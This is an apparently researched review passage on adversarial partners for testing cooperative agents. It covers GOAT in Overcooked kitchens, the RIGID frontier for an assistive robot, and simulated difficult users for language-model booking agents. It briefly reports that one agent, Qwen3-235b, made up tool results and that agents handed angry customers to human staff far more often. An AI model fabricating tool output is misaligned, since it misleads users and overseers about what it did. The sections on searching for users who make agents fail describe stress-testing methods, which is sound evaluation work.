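An adversary that only seeks the lowest score can find partners that don't cooperate, even when every partner comes from a model of cooperative play. Chaudhary and colleagues trained such an adversary in the Multi-Strategy Counter kitchen, with the decoder still frozen. It settled on a single region of codes where the partners earned very little, including one that stood still in a corner and made no attempt to cook. An agent trained this way did much worse with a human proxy than one trained with GOAT.

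The decoder could produce such a partner because its training games included weak players. These players came from a population trained with MEP, a method that rewards self-play policies for behaving in varied ways. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an MEP population as containing policies saved at the start, middle and end of training, so it includes complete beginners.

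Regret removes the adversary's incentive to choose the partner in the corner. Two copies of that partner score zero together, while the agent can still score by cooking alone, so the difference in the last step is negative.

The result also shows that freezing the decoder alone doesn't prevent sabotage. In Forced Coordination, a partner who stands in a corner keeps every agent's score at zero. According to the ICLR abstract, the frozen model keeps the partners realistic, while Chaudhary and colleagues' conference slides credit regret with preventing sabotage. The method needs both, because regret rules out the idle partner and the frozen decoder is supposed to rule out handshakes, which regret alone would reward.

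### Tests in simulation

Chaudhary and colleagues used CoMeDi to train four cooperative policies in a matrix game, then fitted a model with two-number codes. Across the range of codes, the model's decoder switched only among the cells those four policies used. In a second matrix game, where the rewards changed smoothly enough to guide the search, the adversary concentrated on particular regions.

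This is encouraging, but a matrix game ends after one move. A partner in a kitchen makes 400 moves and may face situations that no recorded player encountered.

The researchers then trained agents in Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter and tracked their scores when playing with a human proxy. Over five runs, GOAT's agents improved faster than those from four other methods, including GAMMA, and finished with higher scores in both kitchens. A full comparison of training resources would also have to count the extra game each partner plays with its copy.

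### Forty people

Forty people recruited online took part in the main test. Each played six rounds, one with GOAT's agent and one with each of five others, in random order. The other agents came from GAMMA, MEP, Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and training with a behaviour clone.

In Multi-Strategy Counter, people scored 38 percent more with GOAT's agent than with the previous best, GAMMA's. In Counter Circuit, GOAT beat three of the five methods but did not differ significantly from GAMMA (p = 0.349) or MEP (p = 1.0). Chaudhary and colleagues suspect that all three agents were close to the best possible score there. GOAT's lead with the proxy in that kitchen disappeared when the partners were people, and neither the generative model nor the adversary brought a measurable benefit over plain MEP there.

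The reported p-values for Multi-Strategy Counter are too small to be credible. The one for GOAT against CoMeDi is 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁸¹. Forty people who each play one round per agent provide at most 40 scores for each agent. With so few scores, a p-value that small would require the two averages to be more than 1,700 standard errors apart. The tests probably counted units smaller than a round, such as timesteps, as separate observations. A lead of 38 percent may well be real, but it is less certain than these p-values imply.

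Participants also rated GOAT's agent as more adaptable in the harder kitchen than in the easier one, and about as frustrating as the other agents.

### A second comparison with GAMMA

Yang and colleagues retrained both methods for games in which each player sees only a small area around itself. Most of their tests used Burrito, another cooperative cooking game. They also tested a version of Counter Circuit with tomatoes, and a mining game in which gold earns a reward only if both players dig at the same spot within three timesteps. The partners were all artificial and unfamiliar to the agents. The last column shows results for their own method, PIP (Predicting Intention of Partner).

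| Task | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burrito: Open | 163.3 | 165.5 | 249.0 |
| Burrito: Hallway | 57.7 | 61.5 | 78.1 |
| Burrito: Forced-Coord | 19.8 | 19.0 | 25.4 |
| Burrito: Ring | 48.5 | 77.3 | 125.8 |
| Counter Circuit with tomatoes | 349.6 | 325.9 | 402.3 |
| Mining | 171.3 | 153.1 | 213.5 |

The differences between GAMMA and GOAT in the first three rows are within the margin of error. GOAT's adversary clearly helped in Ring, but GOAT fell behind in the last two tasks. One of those is a kitchen much like Multi-Strategy Counter, where GOAT had led by 38 percent with human partners. The restricted view and the artificial partners could both have contributed to the different result. The results suggest that the adversary's benefit depends a good deal on the setting.

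PIP builds on GAMMA without using an adversary. It improves the partner model with information from both players' views, and trains the agent to estimate where its partner is and what the partner will do next. These changes raised scores more than searching for difficult partners did, though estimating a partner's position is most useful when the partner is often out of sight. In a study with 66 people, participants also scored highest with PIP and ranked it first most often.

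### What freezing leaves open

Chaudhary and colleagues describe the partners as realistic and human-like, but the decoder learned from games between trained programs. At best, it produces partners that resemble those programs. A decoder can also learn from recordings of people, and Liang and colleagues found that GAMMA did better when it used human data, especially in complex kitchens. (Another approach, covered in the next section, is to have a classifier judge whether a partner's play looks human.)

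The adversary may also choose codes far from those of the recorded games, and the decoder's training doesn't determine what it does with them. A random code of 16 numbers typically lies about 4 from the centre. GOAT sets hard bounds on the adversary's codes and penalizes it for straying from the normal distribution, but these limits may be loose. The published settings include a "mean scaling" of 60, which would let each number average as much as 60 if it works as a bound. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty for moving the average code a distance d from the centre is 0.1 × d²/2. At a distance of 20, five times that of a typical random code, the penalty is 20, which equals the value of one soup if the program counts the penalty in game points.

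Even a random code can land in a region that the normal distribution covers but the recorded games don't. Yang and colleagues call these regions "prior holes" and designed PIP's partner model to have fewer of them. GAMMA would draw a code from a hole only by chance, but GOAT's adversary would select codes from one if the partners there happened to do well with their copies and badly with the agent.

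A partner with an ordinary code can malfunction too. When it plays with its copy, the game probably stays close to the recorded ones. An unfamiliar agent may lead it into situations that were not in the decoder's training data, and it may get stuck, as the behaviour clones did in the Carroll study. The partner then has high regret, so the adversary will keep choosing it, and a tester would blame the agent for a fault in the decoder. The effect is much like that of a handshake, although nobody taught the partner one, because it cooperates with its copy and fails with a stranger. GOAT would not detect this fault, since it measures the partner's competence only from the start of the game. Wang and colleagues measure competence throughout the game because of this weakness.

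The recordings may also include policies that sabotage their partners. Liang and colleagues' approach works with several kinds of population, including CoMeDi's, and in Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, CoMeDi policies blocked the dish dispenser when paired with unfamiliar partners. A decoder could learn this only if the researchers record games between different policies, because the blocking never appears when each policy plays with its own copy. For Burrito, Yang and colleagues recorded all 576 ordered pairings of 24 policies, which would put any such behaviour into the training data. The MEP populations in these experiments carry less risk, because MEP doesn't reward policies for failing with each other.

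The opposite problem is that the adversary is unlikely to produce behaviour missing from the recordings. If every recorded cook goes clockwise round Counter Circuit, the decoder has no examples of a cook going anticlockwise, and the adversary is unlikely to discover that the agent gets stuck when it meets one. The same goes for a person who gets in the agent's way to see what it will do. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on having enough data for the model to learn a range of behaviour rather than memorise a few examples.

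### When a partner's copy is the wrong teammate

GOAT compares the agent's score with a partner to the score that partner gets with a copy of itself. This takes only one more game, whereas ROTATE has to train a separate teammate. But the copy may be a bad teammate. Suppose a cook always waits at a pot for someone to bring onions, then plates and serves the soup. Two such cooks would both wait and never serve anything. The scores below are invented and assume a kitchen where one cook can do the whole job if the partner stays out of the way.

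| Partner | With its copy | With its best teammate | With the tested agent | GOAT's regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does every job, walking counterclockwise | 200 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| Waits for onions, then serves | 0 | 200 | 40 | −40 | 160 |
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 100 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Blocks the serving counter all game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent loses 160 points with each of the first two partners, but GOAT's measure detects only the first loss. It even ranks the cook who waits for onions below the one who blocks the counter, so an adversary choosing between those two would pick the blocker.

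GOAT's regret can underestimate true regret but never exceed it, because no partner scores more with its copy than with its best teammate. A large value means that some teammate could have done much better with this partner, even if only by knowing a handshake. A low value may mean that the agent has no weakness, or that the partner scores poorly with its copy.

How often this happens depends on the recorded players. MEP policies learn by playing with copies of themselves, and a policy can do a different job from each starting position, so many of them will cooperate well with their copies. Some policies do specialize in one job, however, as some of ROTATE's partners did in Counter Circuit. A decoder trained on recordings of people would probably produce more specialists, since people sometimes stick to one job. Two people who only fetch onions can't serve any soup together, so GOAT's adversary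 would gain little by pairing the agent with either of them.

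## How unnatural may a partner be before its failures stop counting?

A tester who wants an adversary to behave like a person has to decide how far it may depart from human behavior. A loose limit lets the adversary break almost any agent by doing something nobody would do, while a tight one keeps it so similar to the agent's training partner that it finds no failures. KL penalties and frozen generative models both leave this choice to the tester. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) avoids choosing a single limit. Its method, RIGID, trains a range of adversaries, from the bizarre to the nearly ordinary, and plots how badly the tested agent does with each.

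### An itch that only one player can locate

The task comes from Assistive Gym, a physics simulator for robots that help people with everyday activities. A person sits in a chair with a robot arm attached. The person has an itch in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm, and the robot has to infer which during the game. The two share a reward, which goes up when the robot scratches the itch and down when the robot is far away or touches the rest of the body. A game lasts 100 timesteps, or about 15 seconds, and counts as a success if the robot makes proper contact for 25 timesteps.

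He et al. trained a simulated person and a robot together, froze the person's policy, and then trained a new robot, the agent being tested, to assist that person. The new robot succeeded almost every time with this partner.

An unrestricted adversary in the chair learns to hide its arm where the robot can't reach it, much as the saboteur in Overcooked stands at the serving counter. The project page for *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* calls this failure acceptable because ordinary users are unlikely to hide their arms. It describes another case as much more worrying, in which the partner jerked its arm slightly and the robot began flailing and spinning. A real user could easily make the same movement by accident.

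### Tracing the frontier

RIGID measures naturalness with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell two sources of examples apart. One source is a set of 40 recorded games between the simulated person and its robot, about ten minutes in all. The other is the adversary's own play. The discriminator learns to output −1 for the recordings and +1 for the adversary. In theory, its output for a given movement settles at

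(a − r)/(a + r)

where a is how often the adversary makes that movement and r is how often it occurs in the recordings. A movement that is equally common in both gets 0. One that is three times as common with the adversary gets 0.5, and one that only the adversary makes gets 1. The adversary's penalty is the average square of this output over its own movements, so these three contribute 0, 0.25 and 1.

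The adversary learns to minimise

(robot's reward) + λ × (penalty for looking unnatural)

With λ = 0, the adversary is trained only to make the robot fail. As λ grows, it imitates the simulated person more closely. λ plays the same role as 1/τ in Qu and colleagues' method, but a KL penalty requires the probability of each of the ordinary partner's actions, whereas a discriminator needs only recordings of that partner's behavior.

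To draw one curve, the program does the following:

1. It picks six values of λ between 0.00001 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
2. For each value, it trains an adversary by reinforcement learning, alternating between updates to the adversary and updates to the discriminator.
3. It gives each finished adversary two scores from 0 to 1. Naturalness is how often the discriminator mistakes the adversary's movements for the simulated person's. Harm, which the paper calls adversarialness, is 0 if the robot's total reward is −200 or better and 1 if it is −1,400 or worse.
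4. It finds the two values of λ between which naturalness changes most, and tries six more values in that range.
5. After three rounds, it draws a line through the outermost adversaries, those that no other adversary beats on both scores.

The fourth step is necessary because a small increase in λ can abruptly turn a bizarre adversary into a nearly ordinary one. He et al. ran the procedure from three random starting points, so each curve required 54 adversaries and 648 core-hours of computing. They call the curve the natural-adversarial frontier. The area under it summarizes the robot's robustness as a single number, with a smaller area meaning a more robust robot.

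### Two robots that look the same at both ends

The harm scores in this table are invented. The areas assume straight lines between the points.

| Naturalness of the adversary | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to robot A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Harm to robot B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.83 |

Robot A fails only when the person moves bizarrely, while robot B fails with fairly ordinary-looking movements. An unrestricted adversary reaches 1.0 against both, and a perfect imitation of the training partner reaches 0.1 against both, so neither test distinguishes them. Testing at a single naturalness threshold may also miss the difference, because the robots look similar at 0.2 and completely different at 0.6.

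*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) applies a similar idea to image classifiers, scoring a classifier over many sizes of disturbance to a picture instead of a single size. The size of a disturbance is easy to calculate, but the naturalness of a movement depends on what the discriminator has learned.

The area also has a weakness in that it weights every part of the naturalness scale equally. If an engineer reduces the harm to robot B by 0.5 wherever naturalness is below 0.2, the area falls by 0.1. The same reduction between 0.6 and 0.8 also lowers the area by 0.1, though it would matter far more to users. He et al. advise testers to look at the full curve as well, since a robot with a small area may still have an isolated weakness that makes it dangerous.

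### What the searches found

The robots given standard training had succeeded almost every time with their training partner, but RIGID found many failures at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8. At those scores, the discriminator misclassified roughly half of the adversary's movements as the simulated person's.

He and colleagues then compared the frontiers of two robots with what people could do in virtual reality. Eight people who had never worked with the robot put on a headset, watched a few successful games, and tried to make similar movements in their own way. Afterward, one of the researchers tried to make the robot collide with the person. All the results lay inside the frontier, meaning that for any failure these people produced, RIGID had found an adversary that did more harm while looking at least as natural. According to the project page, the researcher's failures tended to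 be exaggerated and unnatural.

The paper presents this as evidence that the frontier is exhaustive, meaning that it encloses every failure a person could produce. Nine people are too few to establish that, especially since eight were copying a demonstration. An appendix reports a second search, which replaced the discriminator with a statistical measure of the distance between two sets of recordings (maximum mean discrepancy). This search did worse in some cases but found failures that the first had missed, which is another reason to doubt that the frontier is exhaustive. He and colleagues suggest combining several measures of naturalness.

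The researcher who played the saboteur found one of the two robots easier to break, because extending an arm was enough to send it into an unstable spin. That robot also had the larger area. The paper says RIGID can predict how a robot will perform in use, but its evidence on this point is one person's impression of two robots.

A separate study checked whether the discriminator's naturalness scores agree with human judgment. Fifteen people compared pairs of movements with similar scores, one from RIGID and one from a participant in virtual reality, and judged which was closer to the reference recordings. They saw little difference, as expected if the scores are accurate. But the questionnaire showed each movement as a snapshot of one timestep, so the raters could not have seen a sudden jerk of the arm.

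In two smaller studies, five people each rated 30 pairs of movements. The first used pairs that scored about the same for naturalness but differed in harm, and participants rated the more harmful movement as more dangerous. The second used pairs that were about equally harmful but differed in naturalness, and participants rated the more natural movement as closer to the reference.

### Comparing ways to train a robot

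He and colleagues also used RIGID to compare standard training with three methods that are meant to make robots more robust:

- Population training gives the robot three simulated people to practise with instead of one.
- PALM trains the robot with itches anywhere on either arm, and teaches it to summarise the person's behaviour from the last four timesteps.
- The researchers' own method retrains the standard robot on failures that RIGID has found. They picked out the most harmful adversaries with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 by hand, and used them in 15 percent of the further training.

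| Training method | Area under the frontier | Success rate with ordinary partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Population training | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Retraining on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 1.0 |

The paper states that the existing methods improve on standard training, but by its own figures PALM's area is larger than standard training's. Population training did reduce the area, but its robots failed about one game in six with ordinary partners. Both differences are small, and gaps of less than 0.05 could easily be chance. The paper gives only one area per method and acknowledges that the curves are partly random. Robots from the same standard training had different frontiers when only the random starting point changed.

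Retraining reduced the area by a quarter and kept the success rate at 1.0, so at least some of the failures were probably avoidable. RIGID alone can't show this, even for failures with natural-looking people, because it doesn't check whether any robot could have done better with the same partner. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 0.473 is avoidable. The retrained robot also had an advantage over the others, because it practiced with partners from the same kind of search that later tested it.

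### Natural compared with whom?

A high naturalness score means only that a movement resembles those of one simulated person. When He and colleagues trained several simulated people from different starting points, each moved differently, so a movement that is natural for one could be odd for another. The discriminator might give a real user with a tremor or a stiff shoulder a very low score, and a tester could then dismiss the robot's failures with that user. *Assistax* (2025), a library of simulated tasks for assistive robots, includes tremors, weak joints and a limited range of motion in its simulated people because these are realistic problems for a robot that assists patients.

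He and colleagues acknowledge that their reference people were simulated and recommend using recordings of real people. The method would not have to change, since the discriminator can learn from any set of recordings.

Even with real recordings, the robot's own failures could make a scene score as less natural. He and colleagues say that the naturalness measure in the scratching task relies on the robot's pose, speed and contact forces. The reference recordings come from a robot that almost never failed. If an ordinary movement by the partner makes the robot flail, the discriminator may rate the whole scene as unnatural. The frontier would then make the robot look safer than it is.

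The discriminator also rates each moment separately. If a person repeatedly raised and lowered an arm for 15 seconds, the discriminator might rate the movement as natural throughout because each position is ordinary, although nobody waiting for a scratch would do this. He et al. say the failures they found mostly depend on the person's position at a given moment. A discriminator that followed movement over time could reveal subtler failures, but they expect it to make training harder.

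### Work since 2023

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have rebuilt the frontier from recordings of real human movement. The closest studies used other kinds of test, and each provides only part of what a rebuild would need.

Researchers who test self-driving cars have large collections of real driving data. *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing* (2024) starts with a model trained on such data to predict how drivers behave. An adversary may change the model's weights, but only within a fixed distance of their trained values. That fixed distance is the kind of single threshold that He and colleagues wanted to avoid.

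*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) does trace a frontier for driving. A tester can adjust the model's adversarial weight after training instead of training a new adversary for every point, which would remove most of the computation RIGID needs. As the weight rises, a car that was keeping to its lane starts to cut in aggressively or brake suddenly, collisions become more frequent, and the traffic looks less like the recordings. However, the study uses its frontiers to compare ways of steering the traffic model, while RIGID uses them to compare robots.

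*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) reviews searches that sort the failures of robots working alongside people by chosen traits, like the archive of kitchens that Fontaine and colleagues built. In one task, a simulated person steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot guesses which object the person wants. The search sorted failures by how erratic the steering was and how far apart the objects stood. The robot always finished in time when the objects were far enough apart, however erratic the steering, but it sometimes failed even with a nearly perfect user when they were close together. A frontier based only on the person's behaviour would have missed the effect of the objects' spacing. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest using such searches to speed up RIGID. But the people in these tests were simulated too, and Nikolaidis leaves more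 realistic ones to future work.

*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) shows that real recordings would not settle what counts as natural. The paper compares eight models of drivers with recordings from German motorways. One of its scores covers speed, acceleration, the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed between the two cars. The score is the KL divergence between the model's distribution of each feature and that of real drivers, averaged over the four features. The table shows four of the eight models.

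| Model of a driver | Average divergence (lower means closer to real drivers) | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gipps (hand-written rules) | 0.23 | 0% |
| Intelligent Driver Model (hand-written rules) | 0.31 | 0.06% |
| Behaviour clone | 0.03 | 63% |
| Random accelerations | 0.05 | 91% |

This score rates a car that accelerates at random as more human than one that follows sensible rules. It measures how common each speed or distance is, but not whether they make sense together. Other scores ranked the models differently, and their rankings often changed when Jiang and colleagues summarised the movements in other ways. The researchers didn't test a discriminator like RIGID's, but a discriminator also depends on which features it receives.

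Jiang and colleagues also asked which human models make the best practice partners, using the driving models and six models of a person handing over an object. No measure of human-likeness reliably identified the best one. In the handover task, the model that scored best on one common measure, the Fréchet distance, was always the worst partner of the six. Robots that had practised with the crash-prone data-driven models generally coped well with orderly drivers, while those that had practised with random drivers did badly. They suspect that difficult partners are useful only if their behaviour keeps some structure, which fits He and colleagues' decision to retrain on adversaries from the middle of the naturalness scale. But the pattern was weaker in the handover task, which is closer to scratching an itch because both players have to cooperate.

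Discriminators with both real data and a memory exist for written conversation. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) trains one on real sessions with a mental health chatbot. After each user message, the discriminator reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability that the user is real. A sharp fall in that probability shows which message gave the simulated user away. The same approach could catch the person who keeps raising and lowering an arm. But *DIAL* rewards its simulated users only for seeming real, not for making the chatbot fail, so it produces no frontier.

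*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between a discriminator's scores and human judges' decisions about whether the user in a conversation was a person. The scores therefore explain about a quarter of the variation in those decisions. The paper also warns that a simulated user trained only to satisfy a discriminator may learn unnatural behaviour that the discriminator does not detect. To prevent this, it adds a second score that falls when the simulated users drift from the real conversations. RIGID's adversary has an even stronger incentive to exploit such gaps, because it is rewarded whenever a strange movement both passes as natural and makes the robot fail. Updating the discriminator throughout training should close some of these gaps, but because it learns from only ten minutes of recordings, it may also reject ordinary movements that the recordings don't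 include.

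## How are language-model assistants tested with difficult users?

An assistant that changes flight bookings depends on its customer, much as one cook depends on the other in Forced Coordination. If the customer never gives a booking number, or insists on a flight that doesn't exist, the assistant can't succeed. These assistants are language models with access to a company's database, and researchers usually test them by having a second language model play the customer. To keep the task possible, they give the simulated customer an achievable goal, make sure it eventually provides the information the assistant needs, and often limit it to a short list of difficult habits.

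### A hidden goal and a database check

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for these tests with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent gets the company's rulebook and tools for reading and changing the database. The simulated user gets a written instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the correct return of the bottle and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

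The instruction must specify every choice that affects the database, or a correct agent could fail because the user picked a different payment card. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each task, removed any ambiguity they found, and ran it again. They tried every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those where the agent rarely or never succeeded.

The conversation still varies from run to run, so they also measured reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, succeeded in about 61 percent of single attempts in the shop, but its pass^8 was below 25 percent.

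The database check has a gap. Sometimes the right response is to refuse a request and change nothing, and an agent that does nothing at all scores 38 percent on the airline tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). (Users who try to talk an agent into breaking company rules are a separate security problem, although *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) identified 13 airline tasks whose instructions call for exactly that.)

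*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the user tools as well. In its telecom tasks, the user has a simulated phone and can check its status bar or switch off airplane mode. A program creates each task by breaking the phone in known ways, then confirms that a known series of repairs fixes it and that the problem persists until the last repair. The phone's state also limits what the user can truthfully report.

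The researchers then let the agent operate the phone without a user. The success rate rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. As with the informed robot in Fontaine and colleagues' kitchen search, this comparison separates the difficulty of the task from the difficulty of working with the partner.

### When the simulated user makes the mistake

A simulated user can spoil a task without being hostile, by inventing a detail or losing track of its goal. Barres and colleagues read a sample of conversations and found that user errors made success impossible in 13 percent of the airline conversations, 12 percent of the shop ones and 6 percent of the telecom ones. GPT-4.1 failed 26 percent of the shop tasks, so if the sample was typical, user errors could have caused nearly half of those failures. However, the sample contained only 50 shop conversations.

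Later simulators vary in reliability. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a newer benchmark in the same series, found such errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), an ordinary simulated user failed to complete 137 of 500 workflows, even though the assistant chose the right tool 99.98 percent of the time. In half of the errors, the simulated user drifted from its goal, for instance by skipping a step or settling for its second choice too early. A stricter simulator reduced the failures to 34.

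### Four kinds of difficult customer

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, made users difficult on purpose. They took four habits from marketing research and records of real conversations with chatbots:

- The user asks for something the agent has no tool for, such as a window seat when the booking system can't reserve one.
- The user digresses, and complains if the agent ignores the digression.
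- The user becomes impatient after a delay or a failed request, and starts to insult, threaten or hurry the agent.
- The user sends very short messages or cuts them off halfway.

Several safeguards keep the task possible. The user wants the unavailable extras only if the agent can provide them, so an agent that declines can still make the original booking. A tracker divides the user's goal into pieces of information and records which ones the agent has received. If the user tries to leave early, the program adds the missing pieces to the last message. Any information lost when a message breaks off counts as unsent. The user also cannot leave before the agent has had a chance to act. The researchers repeat any conversation in which the agent did not receive all the information.

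Shim and colleagues ran each of 157 tasks from τ-bench and 89 from MultiWOZ, a collection of travel and restaurant bookings, four times. The table gives success rates in percent for three of their five agents.

| Agent and tasks | Cooperative user | Unavailable requests | Digressions | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MultiWOZ | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
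| Qwen3-235b, MultiWOZ | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, MultiWOZ | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, τ-bench | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235b, τ-bench | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, τ-bench | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Users who digressed hurt the agents' performance most. When users asked for something unavailable, some agents kept rereading the same documentation, while Qwen3-235b more often made up tool results. Impatient users made every agent apologise more, which used up some of the 30 steps it had for each task. Even with 50 steps, two of the weaker agents still did worse with difficult users than with cooperative ones.

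At least some of these failures were avoidable. A small model trained only on conversations with cooperative users succeeded 91.6 percent of the time with such users, but only 61.2 percent of the time with users who asked for something unavailable. When the researchers trained it on the same number of conversations, with difficult users in 60 percent of them, its success rates rose to 93.5 and 85.7 percent.

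GPT-4.1-mini scored almost the same with impatient users as with cooperative ones, but the test excluded what may be its most common reaction to an angry customer, which is to hand the customer over to a human employee. The original τ-bench allows this. In an earlier trial of 240 conversations, GPT-4.1-mini did it 17 times with cooperative users and 87 times with impatient ones. Shim and colleagues then removed the option, along with the eight tasks where it was the right answer, because agents used it so often that the results would be of little use for predicting behavior in settings without it.

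### Searching for a harder customer

A fixed list of user habits, like Knott and colleagues' hand-written tests, covers only what its writers thought of. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) presents StressSim, a system that searches for new habits. For each task, it looks for written advice that makes the agent fail when given to the simulated user. A language model reviews earlier conversations and rewrites the most damaging advice, for example by telling the user to reveal information later or to press the agent on something unresolved. The search is limited to 20 conversations per task.

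A conversation is valid only if the user communicates everything the agent needs and passes five further tests: it must sound natural, be consistent, make progress, avoid excessive repetition and genuinely pursue its goal. Other language models act as judges. The search maximises

−(share of the task completed) − 5 × (1 if the conversation is invalid, otherwise 0)

A valid conversation scores between −1 and 0, and an invalid one scores −5 or less, so outright sabotage always scores worse than a valid conversation. But the search uses average scores, so advice that halves the share of the task completed gains 0.5, which would offset the penalty for one invalid conversation in ten. Sharma and colleagues therefore also discard invalid conversations from the final test and run replacements.

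The table shows the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, in percent, over 50 tasks from each set. The middle row for each set gives the results with Shim and colleagues' user who makes unavailable requests.

| Tasks and user | Single attempts | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ: standard | 94.0 | 94.4 | 91.6 |
| MultiWOZ: unavailable requests | 65.2 | 96.0 | 16.0 |
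| MultiWOZ: StressSim | 85.6 | 98.0 | 62.0 |
| τ-bench shop: standard | 58.8 | 78.8 | 32.0 |
| τ-bench shop: unavailable requests | 54.4 | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| τ-bench shop: StressSim | 38.4 | 66.8 | 10.0 |
| τ-bench airline: standard | 38.0 | 56.8 | 24.4 |
| τ-bench airline: unavailable requests | 37.2 | 60.0 | 15.6 |
| τ-bench airline: StressSim | 28.8 | 51.2 | 7.6 |

The paper's headline figures, such as a 69 percent drop for this model, refer to the last column. The drop is smaller for single attempts, at 35 percent in the shop and 24 percent at the airline.

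The middle column helps show whether the tasks were still possible. In MultiWOZ, the agent completed nearly every task with StressSim's user at least once in four attempts, so almost all its failures there were avoidable. In the shop, the share of tasks completed at least once fell by 12 points. Some of those users may have made success impossible in a way the judges missed, or they may just have been very hard to serve. Running a stronger agent with the same users would help settle this.

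StressSim also failed to find the hardest valid user in MultiWOZ, where the hand-written user hurt the performance of all three agents more than StressSim's did. Sharma and colleagues point out that the hand-written user strayed from its goal more often, but that can't explain the result for Gemini 3.8 Flash, because 98 percent of that user's conversations with the model were valid at the first attempt.

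### Simulated users compared with people

Nine judges compared Shim and colleagues' difficult users with users from a simpler simulator and preferred Shim and colleagues' about 70 percent of the time. This shows only which simulator seemed more realistic to the judges, whose idea of a plausible customer may differ from how customers behave.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task, and ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models used to simulate users made the tasks easier than people did.

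The simulated users were too polite and too forthcoming. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its turns, compared with 15.3 percent for people. Only 1 percent of its turns were very short messages, compared with 29 percent for people. People were also more likely to blame the agent when annoyed.

A simulated user can make the agent fail more often without being more realistic. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions. When the researchers described their findings about real users to GPT-5-mini and asked it to behave that way, some of its habits became more human, but the agent's success rates moved further from those with people.

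*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users understated an agent's success with real people on some tasks and overstated it on others. The study used 18 shop tasks, three at each of six success rates, from 0 to 100 percent, that GPT-4o had achieved with a simulated user. The simulated average was therefore 50 percent, and the agent's average with participants in the United States was close, at 45.2 percent. But on the tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of these participants, and on those where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time, it succeeded with 39 percent. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since each simulated rate came from only five runs per task.

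The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with the simulated user and 45 with people to see who was responsible. With the simulated user, the agent alone caused 48.9 percent of the failures and the user alone caused 40 percent. With people, the agent alone caused 24.5 percent, the user alone caused 62.2 percent, and both were at fault in 11.1 percent.

People misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. The fairness conditions are meant to remove such mistakes, so making a simulated user fairer can make it less realistic. Whether the agent should be held responsible for these failures is partly a matter of judgement. Yao and colleagues suggest that real users vary in skill and knowledge, and that "the onus is on the agents" to cope. An agent that repeated the order back to the customer might catch some mistakes, but it could do little for a customer who never mentioned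 half of what they wanted.

Newer simulators are better at sounding human. In a blind test in *PersonaForge* (2026), judges took simulated users for people 72 percent of the time and real users 75 percent, though there were only 16 conversations of each kind. But *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared simulators with 483 recorded conversations between people and an agent, and found that the agent's successes and failures with the most human-sounding simulators did not always match those with people.

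Their own method, CUE, turns a recorded conversation into a list of numbers, as GOAT does with a recorded cook, and then turns the numbers into written instructions for a simulated user. The agent's results with CUE's simulated users were closer to its results with people than they were under the other methods that give the simulator a persona. CUE copies recorded users or draws new ones at random, and does not search for the hardest ones.

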